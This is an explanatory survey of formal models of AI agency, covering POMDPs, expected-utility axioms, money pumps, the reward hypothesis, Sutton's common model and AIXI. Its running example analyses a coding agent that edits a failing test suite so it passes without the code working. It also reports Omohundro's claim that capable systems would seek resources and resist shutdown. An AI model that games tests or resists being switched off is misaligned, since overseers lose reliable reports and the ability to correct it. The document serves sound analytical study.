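# Formal Models of Agency for AI Systems: Which to Use, and Whether a General Model Is Needed

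## What a formal model of an agent contains and what it is used for

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. A formal model of an agent specifies mathematically what the system can observe, what it can do, and the rule that connects its observations to its actions. Researchers have written such models for robots, chess programs and thermostats. They now most want to model programs that use large language models to browse the web, write and execute code, and work on a project for hours without a person directing each step.

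AI safety researchers use formal models to reason about situations that nobody has tested yet, but they disagree about which model to use. One tradition treats an AI system as a maximiser of expected utility, which is the model of rational choice that economists use. Others treat it as a learner, as a reasoner with limited computation, or as a player in a game. Some researchers doubt that any general model helps much and would rather describe a particular system's training, tools and track record. Most researchers still share a basic vocabulary.

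### The common parts

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions affect and its observations come from. The history is the record of observations and actions so far, and a policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on the history.

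Russell and Norvig strictly distinguish the policy, which they call the "agent function", from the "agent program", the code that implements it. In principle, an experimenter could write out the agent function as a table by trying every sequence of inputs and recording the responses, without examining the program. The table would be infinite unless the length of the sequences were limited. Two completely different programs could have the same table.

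This definition is broad. Russell and Norvig accept that it covers even a pocket calculator, which "chooses" to display 4 when given 2 + 2, though they say that this analysis would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They regard the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, which need not divide the world into agents and non-agents. Goodwin's framework in *Formalizing Properties of Agents* (1993) is similarly broad and covers both robots and thermostats. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, is much stricter and requires an agent to have a goal, a memory, an interface to an environment, and a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the system runs. This excludes a language model that retains nothing between prompts, and a program that manages a cluster of servers by rules its developers fixed beforehand. Whether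 an agent must have goals or beliefs is therefore disputed, and the basic definition does not settle it.

It also leaves open where the agent ends and the environment begins. Goodwin's rule of thumb was that the environment is whatever existed before the builder started, and the agent is whatever the builder added. This works for most robots but less well for a language-model program, where the trained network, the software that executes its commands and the file where it keeps notes may all arrive together. A modeller can count the notes as memory inside the agent or as part of the environment, and the two choices give different policies for the same product.

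The last common part is a standard of success, which Russell and Norvig call a performance measure. In their example, a designer scores a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. A rational agent could maximise that score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it again. Scoring the cleanliness of the floor instead removes the problem. In general, they advise scoring states of the environment, because an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deceiving itself. They define a rational agent as one that, for every possible history, picks the action with the best expected score given that history and its built-in knowledge, so an agent that does this is still rational if bad luck gives it a low score.

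### The partially observable Markov decision process

Most formal work on agents starts from one piece of mathematics that puts these parts together. Operations researchers developed the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, from the 1960s onwards, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, gave what became a standard statement of it for AI. It has six ingredients:

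- a set S of states that the world can be in;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a set Ω of observations;
- an observation rule O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a), the immediate payoff of taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only the observation o and has to infer from the history what the state might be. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

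What it works out is a belief b, a probability for each state. After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition rule to the old belief. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, with a goal in the third. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. At first the robot knows only that it is not at the goal, so it gives each of the other squares a probability of one third. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, become 0.100, 0.450, 0 and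 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly sure that it is in the fourth square, even though that square looks the same as the first two. A correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the agent can discard the history and act on the belief alone.

The transition and observation rules together make up a world-model, an account of how the environment works and how actions change it. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the planner's world-model is complete and correct, but a real agent's may not be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone whose world-model is definite but wrong. Its map marks a highway as the customer's address, so it leaves the pizza in traffic.

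A world-model and a policy together give every complete course of events a probability. This is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probabilities of each observation, action and change of state along the way. Levine builds two different agents on this base. The first adds a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The second comes from theoretical neuroscience. Its goal is a probability distribution over preferred observations, and it picks policies that make those observations likely and also bring information. The POMDP is best thought of as a common framework for both agents. It specifies an agent's situation but leaves open what the agent pursues and how it computes.

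In a POMDP, "reward" is by definition what the agent maximises. In machine learning, it is a number that a training process gives a system for its behaviour, and Levine points out that the trained system often does not adopt it as a goal. It is safer to call the quantity in the model "utility" and keep "reward" for training.

### A coding agent with a failing test suite

For example, suppose a user asks a coding agent to finish a change to a program. The project has a test suite, a set of automatic checks that the code behaves as it should, and the suite fails. The agent can repair the code, edit the tests until they pass, or ask the user what the program should do and continue based on the answer.

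| Action | Tests end up passing | Code really works |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Edit the tests | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ask the user | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These probabilities are an invention for the sake of the example. No measurement of any real system stands behind them.

The hidden state is the actual fault and what the user wants. The observations are the test log, the source files and the user's messages, and the table summarises a world-model. The table lacks a standard of success, and the ranking of the actions depends on that standard. Editing comes first, at 0.95, if success means passing tests, but if it means working code, asking comes first at 0.8 and editing comes last by a wide margin. Repairing comes first under neither standard, but it would if working code were worth 1 and the standard subtracted more than 0.2 for interrupting the user.

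The case also shows why the observation rule has to include the action. A passing suite is decent evidence that the code works after an honest repair, but close to worthless after the agent has edited the tests, and anyone who reads only the final log will miss the difference. With the numbers above, if the agent has edited the tests, the chance that the code works given that the tests pass is at most 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5%.

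In a POMDP, asking the user is an action like the other two. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both. Asking a question takes time as well as providing information, and the agent also learns something about the fault from a failed repair.

### What a model claims

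Suppose a researcher models this agent as a maximiser of the probability that the tests pass. She could mean three things by it.

She could mean that the agent chooses as such a maximiser would, whatever goes on inside it. This is an as-if model, and a record of the agent's choices is enough to test it. She could mean that something in the agent estimates the chance of a passing suite and that this estimate drives the choice. This is a mechanism model, and testing it requires evidence about the agent's internals, or at least experiments that would distinguish this mechanism from others with the same outward behaviour. Or she could mean only that a perfect agent with this standard would choose this way. This is an ideal model, and misbehaviour by real coding agents doesn't refute it, though one can ask how close they come to it.

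Goodwin took some care to separate as-if claims from claims about mechanism. He judged an agent's success only by its outward behaviour. If the task is to find out whether it is raining, he would change it to opening an umbrella when it rains, so that success can be judged without ascribing a belief about rain to the agent. He also defined properties that apply only to agents with an internal model of the world, such as whether the model predicts accurately and whether the agent acts in line with it.

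*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) is the best-known source in AI for the idea that one can describe an agent apart from its machinery. It was a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and became a much-cited paper in 1982. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from circuits up to programs, and Newell proposed another level above the program. At the knowledge level, a system has a body, knowledge and goals, and it obeys a single law, the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. An observer who can guess the agent's knowledge and goals can predict its behaviour without knowing how it processes information.

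Newell's proposal does not fit under any one of the three claims. He held that the knowledge level really exists and offered it as a scientific hypothesis, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar "intentional stance" left the matter to the observer. Yet he also held that no structure in the machine is the knowledge, and that the agent has data and processes that let it act as if it knew. He called the level radically incomplete and illustrated this with a short story in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One door hides a tiger, and the other hides a rival whom he will marry. A full list of what the princess knows and wants does not settle what she does. Similarly, when a coding agent has the goals of meeting a deadline and delivering correct code, and the user is slow to reply, its knowledge and goals do not settle what it does.

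One could close the gap by assuming the agent has a complete set of preferences over every combination of outcomes. Newell rejected this because he thought such preferences would determine each choice directly, so goals and knowledge would no longer explain the agent's actions. His objection still counts against utility models.

### One model, different uses

Researchers use models of agents to predict what a system will do, to design systems, and to prove things about classes of systems. A model's success at one of these is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

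A thermostat can be modeled as an agent that wants the room at 20 degrees. In an ordinary house, this model predicts the thermostat's behavior well. It is also a good specification, since an engineer who wants to build a better thermostat needs to know what the device is for but not how the old one worked. Levine suggests connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. An agent that wanted 20 degrees and understood its situation would stop switching the air conditioner on, but the thermostat switches it on whenever the temperature drops, which makes the room even colder. Describing the thermostat as a switch that closes below a set point predicts its behavior in both cases. An as-if model that fits every observation made with the heater therefore could not support a safety guarantee for the thermostat with the air conditioner.

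The model of a perfect chess player is excellent for proofs but poor for predicting what a given program will play. It can be used to prove that from any position either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, even though nobody can compute which for most positions. Newell's knowledge level sometimes gives better predictions. He cites the sort of remark programmers make about a chess program, that it cannot avoid a tie because it does not know about repetition of positions. From that remark, a programmer can predict a specific failure and work out what to add, but cannot predict how long the program will take to find a move, because that depends on its processing. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* turns the point into a test: a system is predictable at the knowledge level if the principle of rationality is enough to predict its behaviour.

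An as-if model of the coding agent that a developer has fitted to last month's logs may forecast next month's well enough, but then fail when she makes the test files read-only. One can also easily prove that every agent that maximises the chance of passing tests, and whose world-model contains the numbers in the table, will edit the tests. The proof does not establish whether any product on sale is such an agent, which is an empirical question.

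### One general model, several, or a particular description

A researcher who wants to reason about capable AI systems can look for one general model of agency, choose among several general models depending on the task, or focus on describing the particular system.

Foster argues for a single organising idea. The notion of a process gave operating systems something to schedule and isolate, and he thinks the notion of an agent could similarly give computer science a way to handle budgets, authority and oversight for programs that decide at runtime what to do. He distinguishes the two by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." But he offers his four-part definition as a conceptual decomposition and says that a rigorous formal model remains to be built. Levine's pair of agents on a common base is closer to the second option. He presents the active predictor alongside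 the utility maximiser because exact expected-utility maximisation assumes unlimited computation, which no real agent has.

The third option would start with facts about this particular coding agent, such as whether its developers trained it on tasks scored by passing tests, whether it can write to the test directory, what instructions it has about asking, and how often it edited tests in earlier runs. These facts could settle what to expect of this agent faster than any theorem. But they may no longer hold for the next version, and they are hard to get for a system that does not exist yet, which is the case where a general model is most attractive.

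How attractive a general model is depends on questions of fact and argument that are still disputed. If growing capability pushes systems towards maximising some utility function, a general model will describe future systems better than present ones. If the utility model can fit any behaviour, its description will be true but useless. A mechanism model applies only if capable systems contain something like beliefs and goals. A safety engineer will also want to see a case where the general theory made a particular system safer.

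The options can also be combined. Newell expected people to use his knowledge level together with rough facts about processing, as they do when they predict one another. For example, they assume that a friend will act on what she knows, but allow that she may have forgotten it.

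## The agent as a maximiser of expected utility

Economists model a rational agent as one that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Real people often depart from this model, in ways that behavioural economists study. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was trying to build a self-improving program, accepted that the model describes people poorly but predicted that it would describe AI systems much better. He argued that a self-improving program would look for its departures from the model and remove them, because each one is a way of losing something without gaining anything in return. The argument relies on a theorem that connects consistent preferences with utility.

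### The four axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over a set of outcomes. A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the four axioms:

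- completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both;
- transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C;
- continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C;
- independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity means that an agent with a middling option will gamble on something better if the risk of something worse is small enough, and will refuse if the risk is large enough. Independence means that an agent that prefers A to B will still prefer A when there is some chance that a third thing happens instead of either.

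If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that

A ≽ B exactly when Σ A(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ B(ω)u(ω)

where A(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in lottery A. The agent therefore ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

A coding job with three possible outcomes shows where utilities come from. The agent most prefers working code that passes the tests, then broken code that passes them, then code that fails them. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The agent then chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. It takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and refuses it when p is close to 0, so at some value in between it is indifferent. If that value is 0.3, the middle outcome has utility 0.3. By independence, the agent likes any lottery exactly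 as much after the middle outcome is replaced with its equivalent gamble. Every lottery over these outcomes therefore reduces to an overall chance of the best outcome, and that chance is its expected utility.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary. Levine notes in stating the theorem that u is unique only up to replacing it by au + b, where a is positive, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. We can therefore ask whether one improvement matters twice as much to an agent as another, but not how much utility the agent has in total.

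The theorem shows that the agent makes all of its choices as if it were maximising the expected value of one set of numbers. It does not determine what the agent values or require the agent to compute anything. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a reference page by a group that studies the structure of agents, adds that the theorem covers a collection of independent choices, not behaviour over time.

### Savage's extension to unknown probabilities

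Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities were given, as they are on a roulette wheel. Most real decisions are more like Omohundro's contrasting example of a horse race, where nobody objectively knows each horse's chance of winning and people can reasonably disagree about it.

The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this case in the 1950s by deriving the probabilities from preferences too. He began with states of the world, only one of which is actual, and with acts, each of which leads to some outcome in each state. His axioms concern only the agent's preferences between acts. An agent that would rather have a prize depend on one horse winning than on another treats the first horse's victory as more probable. If these comparisons are consistent, and if the possibilities divide finely enough, they fix a numerical probability for every event. The agent's preferences then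 yield a utility function as well, and it ranks acts by

EU(a) = Σₛ Cr(s) U(sₐ)

In Bales's notation, Cr(s) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in state s, and sₐ is the outcome of act a in that state.

Nobody gives a coding agent the probability that its repair will work, but an observer could infer one from its choices. The observer offers the agent a choice between a prize if the repair works and the same prize if a wheel with known odds stops on red, then adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of red is 60%, it acts as if the repair has a 60% chance of working. This method works only if the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the repair succeeds. Savage's theory needs a similar assumption to separate what an agent believes from what it wants.

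### What it costs to violate the axioms

Omohundro admitted that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of such axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that a system is worse off if it breaks them. He calls this kind of weakness a vulnerability, meaning that it uses up the system's resources and brings no benefit by the system's own standards.

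The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who did much to develop the argument, illustrates it with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice when a trader offers him pineapple instead for one cent, and he pays. The trader then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free. The customer accepts both swaps and ends up with mushroom again and one cent less.

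If the customer prefers each new topping enough to pay a cent for it, the trader can charge him for all three swaps and start again, taking three cents each round. A customer who began with $10 would have one cent left after 333 rounds and would still be holding a slice of mushroom pizza. This scheme is called a money pump, and any consistent ranking prevents it, whichever topping comes first. For example, a customer who ranks onion above pineapple and pineapple above mushroom will refuse to swap his onion slice for mushroom. With any other consistent ranking, he would refuse to pay for at least one of the swaps.

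Violating independence can also cost an agent money. Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, the first requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m), and the second requires u($1m) < 0.9 × u($5m).

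Yudkowsky imagines how someone with both preferences could be exploited, using a switch set to the $1 million option and a coin that decides whether the game takes place. Before the toss, the player faces a 50% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin allows the game to go ahead, he now faces a 90% chance of $5 million and pays another cent to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved him one cent if the coin cancelled the game and two cents if it didn't.

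Beliefs can be inconsistent in the same way. An agent might give heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7. If a bet returns 0.8 of an apple on either result, the agent values it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. It will therefore trade one apple for the bet and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple.

Few systems will ever meet such a trader, but a system can waste resources without one. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. The administrator could pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 for hygiene training that saves an expected 100 patients. If he buys the transplant and turns down the training, he could have saved more people with the same money. If no such change to his spending would save more lives, he behaves as if he puts a consistent price on a life, apart from complications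 with options too large for his budget. This example applies to AI more easily than the pizza example, since any system with limited time or computing power has to divide it between competing uses.

Yudkowsky offers these demonstrations as intuitive grounds for expecting a theorem, not as proofs. He points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. Roughly, Wald showed that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or does strictly worse than a rule that does.

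### From avoidable losses to a prediction about AI

Bales turns this line of thought into an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least roughly as cognitively capable as humans. It has three premises:

- exploitability: for each of the four axioms, someone could offer an agent that violates it a series of trades leading to a guaranteed loss;
- avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way;
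- informativeness: knowing that AGI will behave as if it maximises expected utility helps people to make useful predictions about what it will do.

Exploitability and avoidance together imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem it will then behave as if it maximises expected utility. This conclusion can be derived without informativeness, but would have little point without it. Bales reconstructs the argument to test it and rejects all three premises as they stand.

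The argument applies to AI only on the premise that AI systems will avoid being exploited. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical assessment of Omohundro's work, points out that the theorem does not directly imply that an exploitable system will be driven to change, so the pressure to change has to come from something else.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, describes two outside pressures on irrational agents. Competitors in a market profit by finding an agent's irrationalities and taking its money, while in evolution rival species exploit irrationalities and natural selection tends to remove them. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that something is currently exploiting. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Its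 ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers, so evolution had never corrected the mistake.

A system that can inspect and rewrite itself can search for situations in which it would waste resources and fix the problem before those situations arise. Omohundro therefore expects self-improvement to push systems towards rationality more strongly than competition does, provided that removing a weakness does not take too many resources.

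Yudkowsky's version depends less on self-improvement. In *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, Yudkowsky and Bagiński argue that the practical ways of building a very powerful agent tend to involve strong and general optimisation, and that a very powerful agent would probably optimise itself. Either would be enough to produce the same result. Levine likewise expects competition to favour agents that look like maximisers. He adds that reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, already scores their actions against an explicit numerical objective, although the trained agent may end up pursuing something else.

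### Behaviour, machinery and ideals

Bales says he is concerned only with how systems behave. He thinks it does not matter for prediction whether they contain a utility function or merely act as if they did. Yudkowsky's claim is also about behaviour, but only behaviour that human observers can detect. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, which hosted much of his work on AI, argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any incoherence easy enough to compute that humans could predict it. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. A powerful system might still go in circles in ways too subtle for people to notice, but it would look to them like a maximiser.

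Omohundro goes further in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argues that self-improving systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions, which he expects them to protect. A programmer may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm. If the system can foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves, it has a reason to state those goals clearly, because a careless change could otherwise alter them. His example is an agent that loves books but ends up burning them after a mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist.

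In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) treats the perfect maximiser as a limit, comparing rational systems to "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. In his view, a sufficiently powerful system should come close to the best behaviour possible with its resources, and move closer to full rationality as it acquires more of them.

Dovetail's researchers treat the utility maximiser as both a mechanism and an ideal. They define it as an algorithm that maximises utility by construction, and they use it as a standard for comparison. They do not expect to find a single ideal agent, since the best agent that any computer could run is a different standard from the best agent that could run in a reasonable time. It is not yet clear which standard will be more useful for AI safety.

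Even researchers who doubt that AI systems will become maximisers have reasons to use the model. It is simple, with one function for beliefs, one for goals and a rule for combining them, and it applies whatever the system is made of. Omohundro said in 2008 that his argument did not depend on whether systems were built from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, and he used this generality to predict that very different systems would seek resources and resist being switched off. Yudkowsky adds that no rival model is supported by nearly as wide a range of theorems.

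### The coding agent as a maximiser

For the coding agent with the failing test suite, the two standards of success are two utility functions. Editing the tests has the highest expected utility, 0.95, if utility is 1 when the tests pass, but asking the user has the highest, 0.8, if utility is 1 when the code works.

An agent may also care about both working code and passing tests. Suppose it assigns utility 1 to working code, v to broken code that passes the tests, and 0 to code that fails them. Suppose also that working code always passes, and that broken code passes only if the agent has edited the tests. Asking the user still has an expected utility of 0.8 and repairing the code 0.6, but editing the tests now has 0.05 + 0.90v. Editing has the highest expected utility only if v is above about 0.83. If v is 0.3, editing has an expected utility of 0.32, so the agent asks the user.

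An agent with v = 0.9 values editing at 0.86, so it edits. The model also predicts that the agent would ask instead if clearer answers from the user raised the chance of success after asking to 0.9. A developer could test that prediction without knowing anything about the agent's internals.

The model's separation of beliefs from goals is also useful here. Suppose another agent wants only working code but wrongly believes that the tests are out of date. It thinks that editing them to match the user's request will leave working code with probability 0.9, so it edits them. In the log, it looks the same as an agent that wants only passing tests. If the developer shows both agents a specification proving that the tests are correct, the mistaken agent lowers that probability to 0.05 and asks the user. The other agent edits the tests anyway, because they will still pass with probability 0.95. Better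 information corrects the mistaken agent, but the developer has to change what the other agent pursues or remove its access to the tests.

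## The agent as a learner in an unknown world

An agent needs probabilities to maximise expected utility, and in the examples so far the coding agent had a complete table of them. In reinforcement learning, the agent instead does not know how its environment works and has to find out by acting. It receives a reward at each step and adjusts its policy over time to collect more reward.

### Learning from reward

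The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step counts as 0.81.

The discount factor γ can change which action is best. Suppose the coding agent gets a reward of 1 when the code works, repairing the code takes two steps, and asking the user takes three. With the success rates used earlier, repairing has an expected return of 0.6γ and asking has 0.8γ². Asking is better if γ is 0.9 (0.648 versus 0.54), but repairing is better if γ is below 0.75. An impatient agent therefore skips the question even though it has the same reward function as a patient one.

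A learning agent doesn't know these success rates. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, works without them. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′, minus the old estimate. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. If the estimate for editing the tests is 0.5, the task ends with a reward of 1, and α is 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.55. The algorithm never builds a world-model, but the agent has to keep trying actions that look inferior, because it cannot learn the value of an action such as asking the user if it never takes it.

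This model takes reward as the agent's goal by definition, even though a trained network may pursue something else.

### Which goals can be written as reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". If the hypothesis is true, a theory of reward-maximising agents covers every agent that has a goal.

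Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that it is trivially true if a goal is one fixed rule for choosing an action in each state, because the designer can give +1 for following the rule and −1 for breaking it. But a designer who can write that reward function already knows what the agent should do, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

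*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of goal a designer might have: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole courses of events. For each kind, the paper identifies goals that no Markov reward function can express, because such a function depends on the current step and not on the earlier history. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

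Suppose a coding agent must indent two files, and the user accepts tabs or spaces as long as both files match. If the designer sets a separate reward for each style in each file, the two matching choices can't both score higher than the two mixed ones. The scores of the matching choices add up to the same number as the scores of the mixed choices, because both sums contain the same four rewards. Including the first file's style in the agent's state solves the problem, since the reward for the second file can then depend on it.

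Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a Markov reward function can express a given task in a given environment, and constructs one if it exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function expressing it in all of them, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will run in may have no correct reward function to give it.

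Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between lotteries over histories. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it has a utility function, and a designer can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that has happened. For a Markov reward, the preference must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ(t), which may vary from step to step. Utility then takes the form

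u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The indentation task violates the fifth axiom, because using tabs in the first file makes the agent prefer tabs in the second, and using spaces reverses that preference.

Other goals violate the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that limit the expected amount of some harm, which people often give as instructions. Suppose a coding agent must finish as many features as possible while causing at most one outage on average. Plan A finishes one feature with no outages. Plan B finishes three features but causes two outages, which is over the limit, so the agent prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or nothing happens. Plan B then averages 1.5 features and one outage, which is within the limit, while Plan A averages half a feature,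 so the agent prefers B. The independence axiom rules out this reversal.

The reward hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others, and a designer who writes a Markov reward function accepts all five axioms. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward to a language in which two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. Researchers can then ask what other languages for goals can express. For example, Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) extended reinforcement learning to goals such as keeping a return within a given range.

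### A common model of the decision maker

The return defines what the agent is after but not how the agent is built. Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, looked for components that psychology, neuroscience, economics, control theory and AI already share under different names. He left out anything that matters to only one field or is specific to our world, such as vision, language and other agents. Four components remained:

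- perception, which turns the stream of observations and actions into a "subjective state", a running summary of what matters for the next choice;
- a reactive policy, which quickly maps that state to an action;
- a value function, which estimates the cumulative reward that will follow from the state;
- a transition model, which predicts the next state for each possible action.

To plan, the agent simulates actions with the transition model, scores the results with the value function, and then changes its policy. A coding agent built this way might at first be inclined to edit the tests. It could then predict that the user will notice the edit, give that state a low value, and ask the user instead.

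Sutton finds each part in several fields. Control theorists have long called value functions "cost-to-go", and economists call them utility functions. Neuroscientists have interpreted bursts of dopamine as errors in a value function. The psychologist Edward Tolman explained rats' behaviour in mazes by a "cognitive map", which Sutton counts as a transition model.

This is a mechanism model, though Sutton concedes that few agents have all four parts fully developed and that the model omits exploration and curiosity. Agreement between disciplines shows that theorists find the parts useful, but it is weak evidence that a particular neural network contains them.

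Sutton himself doubts that language models fit. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that reinforcement learning is about understanding the world, whereas language models mimic people. Patel replied that language models have the best world-models anyone has built. The contrast is less sharp for today's coding agents, because developers first train a network to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning to it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that developers typically use the predictive network only as a starting point for the policy and do not have the agent plan with its predictions.

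Sutton's model has not become a standard. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, ask for one standard mathematical model of an environment and one of an agent. The Markov decision process or its partially observable version easily meets the first request, but they find no clear answer to the second. Q-learning doesn't qualify because it is only one algorithm that an agent might run. Without a general description of agents, they argue, researchers struggle to define the difference between agents that use a world-model and agents that don't, or to study where an agent ends and its environment begins.

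"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" proposes, first, that the field develop a standard model of an agent, look for axioms that characterise families of agents, and check both against data from biology, psychology and AI. Second, it proposes treating learning as continual adaptation. Most current work assumes that the agent will find a solution and can then stop learning, but a coding agent's libraries, tools and users keep changing, so it may never reach a final policy. Third, it proposes taking other ways of describing goals seriously alongside reward. The paper sets out a research programme and does not supply the standard model itself.

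### AIXI

AIXI is a learning agent with a complete mathematical definition. Hutter defined it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) by combining decision theory, which assumes that the agent knows the probabilities in its environment, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which does not. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains its construction.

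If the agent knew its environment, it could plan by working backwards from the last step, choosing the best action at each point. Since it doesn't, it plans using a weighted mixture of candidate environments instead. Hutter includes every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones, meaning those with shorter programs. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a program 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

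Let eₜ stand for what the agent receives at step t, an observation and a reward rₜ. The mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p that outputs e₁…eₘ when the agent's actions are a₁…aₘ, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program has to produce each output before it reads any later action. AIXI then chooses

aₜ = arg maxₐₜ Σₑₜ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

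where m is the last step it plans for. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI averages over what it might receive and assumes that it will choose the best action each time.

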